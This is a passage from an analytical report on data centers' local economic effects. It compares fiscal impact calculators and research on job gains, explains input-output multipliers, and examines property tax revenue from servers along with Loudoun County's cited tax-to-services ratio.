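The second step is the most useful, since a project can bring a city enough tax revenue but need more water than the city has. The model also handles equipment sensibly. In the model, a $10,000 server may be worth only $2,500 for tax purposes by its third year, but operators keep replacing servers, so their total taxable value is assumed to settle at about 70% of its starting level. A council can ask what happens to the revenue if the operator replaces servers more slowly.

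Other parts need checking before anyone relies on them. The page gives a rate of about 1.8 gallons per kilowatt-hour for evaporative cooling and a total of about 260 million gallons a year for a 100-megawatt site. At the page's own electricity figure, that rate comes to nearly 1.6 billion gallons, six times as much. The electricity figure is also too high for the stated 90% load, because it equals 100 megawatts running at full power all year. The page is also wrong that a billion-dollar investment with a 75% abatement yields less property tax than a $50 million shopping center. The abated data center would still have $250 million of taxable value, five times the shopping center's.

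The default construction cost excludes servers, which according to the page are often worth three to five times as much as the building, so a user needs a separate figure for them from the developer. CityBase lists the "but for" test as one of its five principles, but the model doesn't calculate what else the land could earn. The user has to work that out separately.

The two calculators can give very different results for similar projects. For a 100-megawatt site running all year, rickecon estimates about 46 million gallons of water, while CityBase estimates 260 million, or 1.6 billion at its stated rate per kilowatt-hour. Much of the difference comes from cooling, because rickecon's estimate is based on a modern low-water system and CityBase's on an evaporative one. For a typical large data center, rickecon gives 157 permanent jobs and CityBase gives 30. So a council should get the developer's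 own figures in writing, use them in place of the defaults, and make them conditions of approval.

### The case for speed and the case for delay

Rickecon argues that people should judge data centers by the same standards as other industries. Hospitals, banks and payroll systems depend on data centers, which can pay substantial property tax even after large exemptions. Steelworks and aluminum smelters also use a lot of water or power, but few people think that is reason enough not to build them. Rickecon attributes much of the opposition to outdated figures and to comparing data centers with building nothing.

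Tyndall and colleagues make the argument at the national level, citing a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. They acknowledge that the benefits of computing spread across the country while the demand for water and power falls on a few places. A national gain gives a county no reason to accept a local loss, but it suggests that the company could afford to compensate the county.

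The campaign guides start with the balance of power between companies and towns. In *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), Local Progress, a network of progressive local officials, argues that companies rely on speed and secrecy and pursue several sites at once so they can drop any town that resists. It says residents get higher bills, pollution and underfunded schools in exchange for a handful of permanent jobs. If that is right, a town should slow the process down before working through a checklist, because following the developer's timetable gives up the town's main advantage.

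Local Progress adapted its guide from the North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* lists options ranging from limits on where data centers can go to outright bans. In *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, the institute recommends pauses of at least 180 days. To show what can follow a pause, it cites Groton, Connecticut, which halted data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those over 12,500. We Build Progress expects little from federal regulators, so its *Data Center Model Policy Guide* also relies on states and localities to limit harm from data centers.

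The argument for delay is strongest where a town has no rules, because a mistaken approval is usually harder to undo than a six-month wait. It is weaker where the town has already done its study and the developer has a realistic alternative site.

The two sides also make opposite assumptions about what would have happened without a tax break. Local Progress counts all forgiven taxes as money taken from schools, which assumes that every company would have come anyway. Rickecon counts all the remaining tax as a gain, which assumes that no company would have come and that the land would have produced nothing.

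### Six subjects compared

The table covers three of the question lists and both calculators. For Tyndall and colleagues, it covers the summary questions at the front of their report.

| | Hubbell Environmental Law Initiative | NDSU | Tyndall and colleagues | *Data Center Fiscal Impact Model* | rickecon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Asked about | Asked about, by phase | Asked about | Calculated as investment per job | Calculated, gross |
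| Taxes | Asked about | Asked about, up to 30 years | Asked about | Calculated for the city | Calculated for all taxing bodies together |
| Power | Asked about | Asked about | Asked about | Calculated | Calculated |
| Water | Asked about | Asked about | Asked about | Calculated | Calculated |
| Land | Asked about | Asked about | Asked about | Asked about | Absent |
| Long-term liabilities | Asked about | Asked about | Absent | Absent from its scenarios | Absent |

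The most worrying gap, in the bottom row, is that neither calculator shows what happens to a budget if the data center closes early. The Iowa tool includes a question about a decommissioning fund, and the NDSU guide has one about restoring the site. The CityBase model's three ready-made scenarios differ only in the tax deal. A city can roughly estimate the effect of an early closure from the model's yearly table by deleting the revenue from, say, year 8 onward and keeping the cost of any pipes, roads or fire equipment it bought for the project.

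Neither calculator includes the cost of noise to neighbors or of higher electricity bills to other customers, so neither is a cost-benefit analysis. A town could use a calculator for the budget and one of the lists of questions for everything else, but it would still have to estimate those other effects itself.

### Who uses them, and whether they work

MPR News' *Data center tool kit aims to help Minnesota cities understand pros, cons* (2026) reports that more than 60 people came to Rochester, Minnesota, on October 9 to try out the University of Minnesota toolkit. They included planners, administrators and elected officials from across the region. Roder had watched nearby Pine Island split over a Google proposal and wanted Byron to have its rules ready before it was "in the heat of battle." The turnout is good evidence that officials want this kind of help, but the workshop took place too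 recently to tell whether it leads them to different decisions.

The same team may produce better evidence. The University of Minnesota Institute on the Environment's *Data Centers, Energy and Water* lists a planned journal article based on exercises in which people work through local decision-making scenarios. The project is due to finish in June 2027.

Organizations have also copied each other's tools, as North Dakota State did with Penn State's and Local Progress did with AI Now's. Copying spreads good questions quickly, but it can also spread bad figures, and several guides may agree only because they share a source.

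A town that used one of these tools this year can't yet compare the forecast with results, because nearly all the tools date from 2026 and a data center usually takes years to plan and build. CityBase reports that it validated its model by entering the details of a $1.1 billion project proposed in Fort Worth and getting results consistent with the city's published figures. But those figures were also projections. The data center hadn't been built, and the city council had just postponed a vote on its tax break. The match shows that CityBase and the city made similar assumptions, and both could be wrong in the same way.

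Someone could run a harder test of a calculator now by entering a data center that opened at least ten years ago and comparing the estimate with the tax it actually paid. Local Progress mentions a possible case in Caldwell County, North Carolina, a state that DataCenterAtlas.org covers. Google received more than $73 million in tax breaks there and paid $5 million in local taxes over 12 years. If both figures cover the same taxes and years, Google paid about 6% of what it would otherwise have owed. A user who left the slider at its default of 50% would have predicted nearly eight times as much revenue as the county's taxing bodies received.

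## Jobs promised and jobs added

Four recent economics studies measure how employment changed in American counties after data centers opened. The gains they report are mostly much smaller than the job totals in announcements, partly because of how consultants calculate those totals.

### How a promised total is built

A promised total usually adds up the three kinds of jobs described in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). Direct jobs are at the site, first in construction and then in operations. Indirect jobs are at suppliers, such as the firm that services the generators. Induced jobs are created when people who work at the site or its suppliers spend their pay on things like groceries and haircuts, and local businesses hire staff to serve them.

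A multiplier compares the total with the direct jobs alone. There are two common versions:

Type I multiplier = (direct + indirect jobs) ÷ direct jobs

Type II multiplier = (direct + indirect + induced jobs) ÷ direct jobs

Some economists leave the direct jobs out of the numerator, so their multiplier of 1.5 means the same as a Type II multiplier of 2.5. A council comparing two consultants' reports should check which definition each uses.

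The indirect and induced figures normally come from an input-output model, which starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. IMPLAN is commercial software with such tables for US regions. JEDI is a family of models from a US national energy laboratory, built for energy projects, that analysts can adapt to data centers. The user enters the project's spending by industry and the share of it that stays in the area. The model then follows the money from supplier to supplier:

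x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

Here f is the project's local spending in each industry, and A is a table showing how many cents each industry spends on local inputs from every other industry per dollar of sales. I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1, and x is the resulting sales in each industry. Multiplying those sales by the usual number of jobs per dollar of sales gives the number of jobs.

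With a single industry, the formula becomes x = f ÷ (1 − a). Suppose the example campus, which has 60 permanent jobs, spends $4 million a year at local firms, and those firms spend 20 cents of each dollar they earn at other local firms. Total sales are then 4 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = $5 million. At six jobs per million dollars, those sales support 30 indirect jobs. If the 90 people in direct and indirect jobs earn a total of $6 million a year and spend half of it in the county, shops take in $3 million. At ten jobs per million, that spending supports 30 induced jobs. The company can then announce 120 jobs, with a Type I multiplier of 1.5 and a Type II multiplier of 2.

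### Why the result is gross

The model assumes an unlimited supply of workers and does not account for where they come from. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, calls this assumption very restrictive because it means that every opening at a data center adds a job to the region. The 120 jobs are therefore a gross figure. Net jobs are the change in local employment that the project causes, after subtracting jobs displaced elsewhere in the area.

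The number of jobs added can be far below the number promised. Suppose 20 of the 60 campus jobs go to people who leave the county hospital, the water utility and local repair shops, and those employers can't replace them. Half of the supplier contracts go to specialists from a city two hours away, which removes 15 of the 30 indirect jobs. Most of the workers live outside the county and shop near home, which removes 25 of the 30 induced jobs. The county gains 120 − 20 − 15 − 25 = 60 jobs, half of the announced number. The campus still employs 60 people, so a count of its workers would show that the company kept its promise.

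Construction jobs can be counted in different ways. Input-output models usually count the jobs from one-time spending in job-years, each equal to one person working for one year. A crew of 1,000 working for one year and a crew of 100 working for ten years both count as 1,000 job-years. A company may instead give the number of workers at the peak, which can be several times the average. Meta's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak and now has more than 300 operating jobs, according to a caption in Site Selection magazine's excerpt from Bahar and Wright, in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. For the same county, an input-output study that Hicks considers well done estimated 154 construction jobs a year and 37 operating jobs for a single data center. The Papillion campus may be much bigger than the data center in that study, but a resident who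 saw only "1,300 jobs" and "154 jobs" would have trouble guessing that both figures could be honest.

### A 100-megawatt example from Brazil

*Brasil como Hub de Infraestrutura Digital* (2026) estimates that one 100-megawatt AI data center would create about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and deployment, and about 1,860 permanent positions. The study was produced by FGV Projetos, the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institution. The companies Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned it, as Santos Filho (2026) notes in *Data Centers: The Error of Generalizing Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts*, and a Scala executive wrote its opening chapter.

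The project costs 25 billion reais, of which 20 billion pays for the client's servers and other computing equipment. The operator spends the other 5 billion on the facility, but some of that buys imported equipment, so only 3.6 billion enters the Brazilian economy. FGV Projetos sensibly ran only this 3.6 billion through its input-output model, a step many announcements omit. The other 86% of the investment therefore supports none of the 12,560 estimated jobs.

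Those jobs are spread across the whole country and every industry that supplies the project, from construction to food, so the town that hosts the data center would get only some of them. They also seem to be short-lived. The study estimates the labor income from the same spending at 590 million reais, or about 47,000 reais per job, which looks like roughly one year's ordinary pay in Brazil, so the 12,560 jobs are probably best read as job-years.

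Bahar and Wright put the operating staff of a typical hyperscale data center at 50 to 200 people, so most of the 1,860 permanent positions would presumably be elsewhere.

FGV Projetos describes the project's economic output as additional to the Brazilian economy, and calls the investment cost-effective because it increases employment, income and production. An input-output model can't support either claim, because it doesn't estimate what the same builders and engineers would have done otherwise, and it doesn't count the costs. Santos Filho, who is otherwise sympathetic to data centers in Brazil, also says readers should interpret the figures in light of the method.

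### Finding a fair comparison

The other approach is to measure what happened in places where data centers opened. This is difficult because companies look for power lines, fiber-optic routes and land, and the counties they pick were often already growing faster than others.

*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison counties can affect the estimated job gain. A standard regression comparing counties that got a large data center with counties that didn't gave a 15% gain in private employment. The estimate fell to about 4% with a synthetic control method, which matches each data center county with a weighted mix of other counties that had followed the same employment path before the data center arrived.

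Hicks applies a difference-in-differences design to quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 for the 254 counties of Texas. The design compares the change in a county's employment after a data center opens with the change in counties without one over the same period. This works only if both sets of counties were growing at the same rate before the opening. Hicks tested that for each industry, and total employment and construction as a whole failed the test. For those, Hicks relies on an event study, which follows employment quarter by quarter for two years before and after each opening.

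Yue and Zeng (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech, apply a similar design to the whole country in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*. They compare counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that have none. But two counties can look alike in the statistics and still differ in something the company noticed, such as a planned substation.

The revised results by Bahar and Wright, summarized in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, deal with that more directly. The two economists collected data on about 1,500 data centers and 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled. They compared the places where companies built with the places where they backed out. A canceled site had usually passed the company's own checks on power, land and fiber, so it is a better stand-in for a built one than an average county. The comparison is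 imperfect because the reason for a cancellation, such as a weakening local economy, could also affect jobs later, and because 52 canceled projects is a small sample.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses instrumental variables, which affect how many data centers a county gets but have no other link to its later job growth. The May version has two. One combines a county's distance from a long-haul fiber node with the growth of data center revenue in China. The other combines the county's share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980 with growth in the rest of the world outside the United States. The idea is that a boom in China can't result from anything happening in one Iowa county, but it does reflect the worldwide demand that sends data centers to counties near fiber. The paper measures changes in about 3,100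 counties between 1995 and 2020, with intermediate points in 2005, 2010 and 2015.

The obvious objection to using the college share is that places with many graduates in 1980 have done well since then for many reasons besides data centers. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect on total employment fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant, and the long-run construction effect almost vanished. Their later abstract describes new instruments, which combine terrain that made fiber routes cheap to build with historical access points to the fiber network. These instruments don't systematically predict how counties did before data centers spread, which is reassuring, and the estimated effects on total employment, construction and wages are still positive.

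| | Compared with | Place and period | Effect on jobs | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, revised (Brookings) | Places with canceled projects | United States, 2003–2024 | Data processing up 56%, telecommunications up 43%; roughly 100–200 jobs in a typical county | None |
| Hicks | Texas counties without a new data center | Texas, 2000–2024 | No significant gain in information jobs; about 195 more in nonresidential building | Not estimated |
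| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without one | United States | Up 3.5% on average; none measurable outside metropolitan areas | Up 5% on average |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties with less historical exposure | United States, 1995–2020 | Up 3.9% for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of data center revenue | Total wages up 5.9% for the same rise |

The percentages in the last row correspond to a roughly 2.7-fold increase in revenue, not to one new data center, so they can't be compared directly with those in the other rows.

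### City counties and rural counties

For a rural county, the most important result is probably Yue and Zeng's finding that data centers had negligible effects on employment and wages in less populous counties. In metropolitan counties, employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. Their explanation is that a city already has the contractors, equipment suppliers and engineers a data center needs, so the center's spending stays nearby, while in a rural county those firms come from elsewhere. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* adds that rural data centers often have fewer than 100 permanent workers, but that the researchers did find a small drop in unemployment in rural counties.

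The earlier version of Bahar and Wright's paper had the opposite result, a 5.6% gain in rural counties and 3.3% in urban ones. But "rural" there meant the smaller half of the counties that got a data center, with the cutoff at around 105,000 private-sector jobs. Many of those counties would be small cities with suburbs, unlike the county of 20,000 households in the example.

These methods are also limited in what they can detect in a small county. If the example county has 15,000 private-sector jobs, the 60 jobs at the campus are 0.4% of the total. In Bahar and Wright's rural group, the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 2.1 percentage points, about five times as much. A finding of "no measurable gain" is therefore consistent with the county gaining all 60 jobs or none of them, though it does rule out the sort of transformation that recruiters sometimes describe.

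### Which jobs the studies count

The estimates in Hicks and the revised Bahar and Wright results are closer than their respective conclusions of zero jobs and 100 to 200 jobs suggest. For data processing, the industry that includes data centers, Hicks's best estimate is 153 net jobs per opening, near the middle of the Bahar and Wright range. The uncertainty range around that estimate includes zero, and Hicks interprets the estimate as zero. That interpretation goes a bit far, since failing to find an effect in noisy data doesn't prove that there isn't one.

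Hicks's second reason, however, is a good one. Data processing, the industry that runs computing infrastructure, is part of a wider information sector that also includes telecommunications, publishing and broadcasting. In the event study, data processing jobs jump when a data center opens and stay up, but total employment in the information sector doesn't grow. Hicks infers that other information employers in the county shrank. Some of this shift may only be reclassification. Since 2010, wired telecommunications companies across the country have lost 294,000 jobs while data processing has gained 256,000, and Hicks suspects that many of these workers do much the same work under a new industry code.

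The revised Bahar and Wright results don't fully fit that account, because telecommunications jobs also increased, though only in counties with hyperscale data centers. Counties with colocation data centers gained data processing jobs but no telecommunications jobs. Bahar and Wright's explanation is that a hyperscale campus needs new fiber lines and people to run the network, while colocation tenants may have no staff in the area.

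Hicks finds a significant gain of about 195 jobs in nonresidential building for each data center, but the wider construction sector again shows no significant growth. The same concrete crew can work on houses one month and a data center the next, so workers from other building sites in the county probably filled some of the 195 jobs. Alvarez and colleagues find that the construction effect is largest by 2005 and 2010 and much smaller after that, as one would expect from work that ends when the building is finished.

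### How long the gains take and who gets the raise

Yue and Zeng's 3.5% increase in employment is a long-run figure. Employment rose by only 0.9% in the first three years. Counties that attracted several data centers within five years of the first one gained more, so the long-run average partly reflects later projects. A county that gets only one campus would probably gain less than 3.5%.

Alvarez and colleagues' job figures end in 2020, and those of Hicks and of Bahar and Wright end in 2024, so none of the three studies can show much about the very large AI campuses that companies are now proposing. It isn't clear whether the job effects of these campuses would be larger or smaller than those of older data centers. Hicks finds larger effects for Texas data centers that opened around 2013 to 2015 than for later ones, perhaps because installation now takes less labor, but an earlier version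 of Bahar and Wright's paper found the larger effect in the later group.

The studies disagree about wages partly because they define them differently. Alvarez and colleagues use tax records, where "wages" means the total earned by all filers in the county. That total rose by 5.9%, but the number of tax returns rose about as much, so wages per return stayed about the same. Yue and Zeng's 5% increase is harder to reconcile with Bahar and Wright's finding of no change. If the 5% is an increase in the average wage, it could come from well-paid newcomers, even if no existing resident got a raise. Yue and Zeng also find larger wage effects at sites run by major technology companies, which pay well.

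### What Bahar and Wright revised

Officials are likely to see two sets of numbers from Bahar and Wright, because the earlier ones still circulate. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* gives the earlier figure of a 4% to 5% gain in total employment. According to an editor's note on the Brookings page, the expanded sample changed the findings on employment, wages and home prices.

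| | Version of May 5, 2026 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | About 770 | About 1,500 |
| Comparison | Weighted mix of counties that never had a large one | Places with announced but canceled projects |
| All private employment | Up 4–5%, about 4,400 jobs in the median county | No figure given |
| Construction | Up 11%, about 700 jobs | No figure given |
| Information sector | Up 22%, about 500 jobs | Data processing up 56%, telecommunications up 43%; roughly 100–200 jobs |
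| Wages | Up about 3% | Unchanged |

The estimates of 4,400 and 150 jobs aren't comparable, because the first covers every private employer in the county, while the brief seems to derive the second from data processing and telecommunications. A fair comparison is between the 150 and the 500 information jobs, or the 290 that the earlier version gave for a county with only hyperscale sites. On either comparison, the estimate fell by about half or more. The wage gain also disappeared.

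In the earlier version, Bahar and Wright tested whether host counties were taking jobs from their neighbors by repeating the analysis for commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labor market. Employment in those zones rose by 1.7%, which they took as evidence that the jobs were new. But the average zone in their sample had about 780,000 jobs, so a 1.7% rise would be about 13,000 jobs, three times the gain in the median host county. Averages and medians can differ a lot, so this comparison isn't proof, but it suggests that the estimates included growth the data centers didn't cause. In the magazine excerpt, Bahar and Wright called the information-sector gain the least settled of their findings, for much the same reason.

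The change also weakens the multiplier in the earlier paper. Bahar and Wright assumed that the median hyperscale county had four large facilities with 125 staff each, or 500 direct jobs. They estimated a total gain of 1,637 jobs, which implied 2.27 additional jobs per direct job. The same calculation gives 4.46 with 75 staff per facility and 1.05 with 200, so the multiplier depended heavily on a staffing figure that nobody had observed. The revised gain of 100 to 200 jobs in the two closest industries is smaller than the assumed 500 direct jobs. Either the facilities employ fewer people than assumed, or other employers in those industries cut jobs.

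A separate, earlier note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), concluded that the growth in data processing jobs reflects the operator's own staff on the site. If that still holds, most of the 100 to 200 jobs are at the data center itself, and there is little evidence that it creates many other local jobs.

### What a community should ask for

Some mayors told Straight Arrow that they could give no specific job figures for their data centers, and others agreed that the number was fairly small. In De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, the mayor expects 150 to 200 jobs. A single number like that is a start, but a council can't check it later unless it knows what the number includes. These five figures would make it possible:

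| Figure | Detail to insist on |
|---|---|
| Permanent posts in each year | Full-time equivalents at the site, split between the operator, its contractors and any tenants |
| Pay | Median base pay for each type of post, without stock or overtime |
| Residents hired | People who already lived in the county a year before they were hired |
| Construction workers | Number on site each month, the share from outside the area, and where they will stay |
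| Jobs beyond the site | The model, the region it covers, the share of spending assumed to stay local, and whether the result is in jobs or job-years |

The split by employer matters because guards, cleaners and maintenance technicians often work for contractors at lower pay, and a company can include them in the job total while quoting the average salary of its own engineers. The one-year rule for residents excludes people who move in to take a job from the count of local hires. The monthly construction figures are also useful outside the economic development office, because a thousand workers from out of state will fill the motels and may push up rents, and the ambulance service needs to know they are coming.

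A town can also try to secure more and better jobs for its residents. The AI Now Institute's *Provide High-Quality, Stable, and Local Jobs* recommends requiring the operator to hire permanent staff locally or to work with community organizations on first-source hiring, which gives local candidates the first chance at each opening. It also recommends that the operator employ its staff directly, and that construction run under a project labor agreement (a contract with unions that sets the terms for the whole job) with a commitment to use local union members.

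These terms would raise the share of jobs that go to residents, but they could lower the net number of jobs added. If a county has only a dozen qualified electricians, a data center that must hire locally will take them from the hospital and the school district. The requirement works better if there is money for training and enough time for people to finish it before the data center opens. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) argues that the usual fast, opaque deals bring short-term construction work and revenue but little lasting benefit, and that competition for large sites now gives regions more room to negotiate.

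The agreement should include the promised job figures and require a yearly report of the actual numbers. Otherwise, the company would risk only its reputation by falling short.

### Net jobs at the example campus

None of the four studies covers a county quite like the one in the example, so a range is more appropriate than a single figure. It makes more sense to start from the 60 jobs at the campus and adjust than to apply Yue and Zeng's 3.5% average to 15,000 jobs. Applying the average would give 525 new jobs, nearly nine for each one at the campus. Yue and Zeng's own results for counties outside metropolitan areas are evidence against using it here.

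| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts at the campus | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Jobs added at suppliers and shops | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Jobs lost at other local employers | −40 | −20 | 0 |
| Net jobs | 20 | 60 | 120 |

The high case is the gross total from the input-output example. It assumes that all spending stays where the model places it and that no one who is hired leaves another job unfilled. It falls within Bahar and Wright's range of 100 to 200 jobs, although their typical county may have several data centers. The low case assumes a county with few unemployed people and almost no suppliers. The middle case is the result of the earlier subtraction, and it is consistent with the possibility that the measured gains are mostly the operator's own staff. All three cases are judgments, and a county could make better estimates with its own unemployment and commuting figures. The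 rural results also don't rule out a gain of zero.

In a cost-benefit analysis, if 30 of the 60 jobs go to residents who each earn $20,000 a year more than they otherwise would, the gain is $600,000 a year, or $30 per household. Over 20 years at a 4% discount rate, the present value of that gain is about $8 million. It falls to about $2 million if 15 residents each gain $10,000 a year, and rises to about $16 million if residents get all 60 jobs and each gain $20,000 a year.

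Construction would also bring residents a one-time gain of about $2 million if Hicks's 195 extra building jobs lasted two years and residents filled half of them, each gaining $10,000 a year.

An extra $10 million in income for residents would benefit a county, but the county could raise as much in a single year by collecting the 1% tax on the campus buildings alone.

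## Local tax revenue over the life of the project

A data center has few workers for its size, so most of what it can add to a local budget comes through property tax. The yearly bill for any piece of property is:

Annual tax = market value × assessment ratio × tax rate

The assessment ratio is the share of a property's market value that state law makes taxable. According to rickecon, Utah taxes homes on 55% of their value and commercial property on all of it. At the same tax rate, a data center there pays nearly twice as much as homes of equal value.

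This formula applies separately to buildings and servers, and the servers can bring in more tax. Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Economics of Data Centers* (2026) gives the example of a $100 million building that holds $400 million of servers. The tax rates can also differ. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, charges $0.805 per $100 of real property and $4.15 per $100 of data center equipment, according to Blue Ridge Leader. A dollar of servers there brings in about five times as much tax as a dollar of building.

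Assessors value servers using a depreciation schedule, which sets the share of the purchase price that remains taxable at each age. In the *Data Center Fiscal Impact Model*, a $10,000 server is valued at $7,000 in its first year, $4,500 in its second, and $2,500 by its third, and it reaches a small residual value by its fifth. When the owner replaces the server, the schedule starts again from the new server's price.

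### The saw-tooth at the example campus

Suppose the example campus gets no tax breaks and its county taxes both buildings and servers at 1%. If the buildings keep their value, they bring in $10 million a year. The servers cost $2.5 billion, and the county lowers their taxable value evenly from 100% of cost in the first year to 20% in the fifth. The average over the five years is 60% of cost, which brings in $15 million a year.

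| Year | Tax on servers | Total, servers replaced on time | Total, servers replaced two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $15 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 5 | $5 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| 6 | $25 million if new | $35 million | $10 million |
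| 7 | $20 million if new | $30 million | $10 million |
| 8 | $15 million if new | $25 million | $35 million |

If new servers arrive on time, the pattern repeats every five years. The county collects $500 million over 20 years, with a present value of about $345 million. It could spend a steady $25 million a year by saving the surplus from the first two years, but it would use up those savings by the end of year 5. If the new servers then came two years late, the county would collect a total of $20 million in years 6 and 7 instead of $65 million.

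A single one-year delay would cost the county $25 million in year 6 but only $5 million over the 20 years, because the later payments would shift back too. A permanently slower cycle would cost more. If the company kept each set of servers for seven years, it would buy three sets in 20 years instead of four, and the present value of the tax would fall to $296 million.

A seven-year replacement cycle for data center equipment is realistic. *The Impact of Data Centers on Virginia’s State and Local Economies* (2026), from the Northern Virginia Technology Council (NVTC), a trade association, gives a range of five to seven years. PFM Group Consulting's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022), written for Prince William County, Virginia, reported that operators seemed to be taking longer to fill their buildings and keeping equipment longer. Even Loudoun has misjudged this revenue. Bacon's *Loudoun’s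 Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs* describes a year when the county expected $11.2 billion of taxable data center property and found $10.1 billion, which left it $60 million short.

Operators often replace servers in batches, which smooths the rise and fall in tax revenue. Total revenue is also steadier in a county with dozens of data centers of different ages. A county with one campus that opened all at once is the most exposed to these swings and should ask the operator for its server replacement plan in writing.

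The depreciation schedule matters as much as the timing. The *Data Center Fiscal Impact Model* assumes a 70% level that doesn't fit its own server example. If the server's taxable value is $1,500 in year 4 and $1,000 in year 5, and the operator replaces a fifth of its servers each year, its servers together are taxed at about a third of their purchase price, or just under half of their first-year taxable value. On that schedule, the example campus would pay about $8 million a year in tax on its servers instead of $15 million.

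Nobody has good long-run evidence on how the buildings' value changes. The Federation of American Scientists sampled taxable values in Loudoun County and in the counties that include Seattle, Chicago, Dayton, Phoenix and Atlanta. The sample covers 2021 to 2026 at most, and those boom years can't show what a building will be worth in year 15. It also has gaps in some places and leaves out personal property. The Federation calls the numbers early indicators and says values vary widely, especially for data centers. Loudoun's data center real estate gained $16 billion in 2024 to reach $41 billion, partly through new construction, and values that rise that fast could also fall. If the campus buildings lost 2% of their value each year, the present value of the tax on them would drop from $136 million to $116 million.

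### How state law changes the answer

In a state that exempts equipment, the example campus would pay only the $10 million a year on its buildings. Minnesota generally doesn't tax business equipment. The county assessor expects the state's first hyperscale data center, Meta's in Rosemount, to have a total tax bill of $2.6 million in 2028, according to Route Fifty's *Big Tech wants to build a data center in your city*. Rosemount says its own share could reach $20 million over 20 years, an average of $1 million a year. The city's revenue in 2024 was $68.8 million.

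Some states limit the levy, the total amount of property tax that a local government may raise. In those states, a new taxpayer mostly reduces what everyone else pays. Suppose the other property in the example county is worth $5 billion and its owners pay $50 million at the 1% rate. If the levy can't grow, the campus lowers the tax rate to about 0.67% in an average year, and the other owners save a total of $16.7 million. Residents benefit, but the county has no extra money for the road the campus needs.

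A fixed levy also makes household tax bills rise as the servers lose value and fall when they are replaced. The tax rate would be 0.59% in year 1, when the servers are new, and 0.77% in year 5. The tax on a $250,000 home would rise from about $1,470 to $1,920 over those four years with no increase in county spending.

State law also determines who receives the money. The West Virginia State Treasurer's Office describes a formula for distributing property tax from data centers. Under the state's ordinary rules, county commissions get an average of 40.5% of regular rural levies.

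Data centers can also reduce a locality's state school aid, because many states give less money to districts with more taxable property. Virginia measures each locality's ability to pay with an index that gives property values half the weight, and a higher index means a smaller state contribution. In NVTC's *2022 Virginia Data Center Report* (2022), the consultants Mangum Economics calculated that Loudoun's index was 0.5450 with data centers and would have been 0.5026 without them. The lower index would have entitled Loudoun to another $73 million in state aid. NVTC correctly presents this as a saving for the rest of Virginia, but Loudoun lost aid equal to about 15% of the tax it received from data centers that year.

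### Where the $26 figure comes from

Loudoun County says it receives $26 in tax for every $1 of services it provides to data centers. Bader repeats the figure in *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, and it has become a standard argument for approving data centers elsewhere.

The ratio appears in the press release for NVTC's *The Impact of Data Centers on Virginia’s State and Local Economies* (2024), another Mangum Economics study. The lead sponsors were the electric utility Dominion Energy and Loudoun County's economic development department. Amazon's cloud business and the data center company CloudHQ also contributed. The county is therefore citing a study it helped pay for, though that doesn't make the ratio wrong.

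The release doesn't show the calculation. The 2022 edition does, and PFM repeated the method for Prince William County:

Cost of services = workers × (pupils per worker × local school spending per pupil + residents per worker × other local spending per resident)

PFM estimated the public cost associated with 650 data center workers in 2022. It used 0.62 pupils and 3.44 residents per worker, at a cost of $7,433 per pupil and $1,562 per resident. The total was $6.5 million, or about $10,000 per worker. Data centers paid $87 million in tax that year, 13.4 times that cost.

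The number of workers is the only feature of the data centers that affects their estimated cost, so halving it while tax payments stayed the same would double the ratio of tax revenue to cost. At $10,000 per worker, the example campus would cost its county $600,000 a year and have a ratio of 42 to 1, well above Loudoun's. That cost doesn't include any spending on roads or fire engines for the campus.

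This makes the ratio very sensitive to a number that counties often don't know. PFM found that three editions of the NVTC study used three different sources for Prince William's data center employment, which gave 252, 241 and then 500 workers. Loudoun's ratio was just over 8 to 1 in the 2018 edition, according to PRWeb's *Virginia's Data Centers Have a Significant Economic Impact, Driving Investment and Innovation* (2018), and rose to 13.2 for 2020 and then to 26.

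The last jump is hard to explain by growth alone. The 2022 edition put the cost of services in Loudoun at $37 million. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, later reported $733 million of data center revenue in the county. At a ratio of 26 to 1, that revenue implies that services cost only $28 million, even though the industry had grown. The years may not match exactly, but the estimate of the workforce or of the cost per worker probably changed.

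The method leaves out several costs:

- **New capacity.** It charges data centers the average cost of existing services. PFM chose averages because the industry was already well established in Prince William, and said that marginal costs, such as a new fire station, can matter more where an industry is growing fast. A rural county's first campus is much closer to that second case.
- **Lost school aid.** Adding the $73 million to Loudoun's costs for 2020 would cut its ratio from 13.2 to about 4.4.
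- **Workers at suppliers and shops.** PFM's economic model credits data centers with 3,010 more jobs in the county. Counting those workers' services, and the extra tax linked to their jobs, gives about 2.6 to 1.
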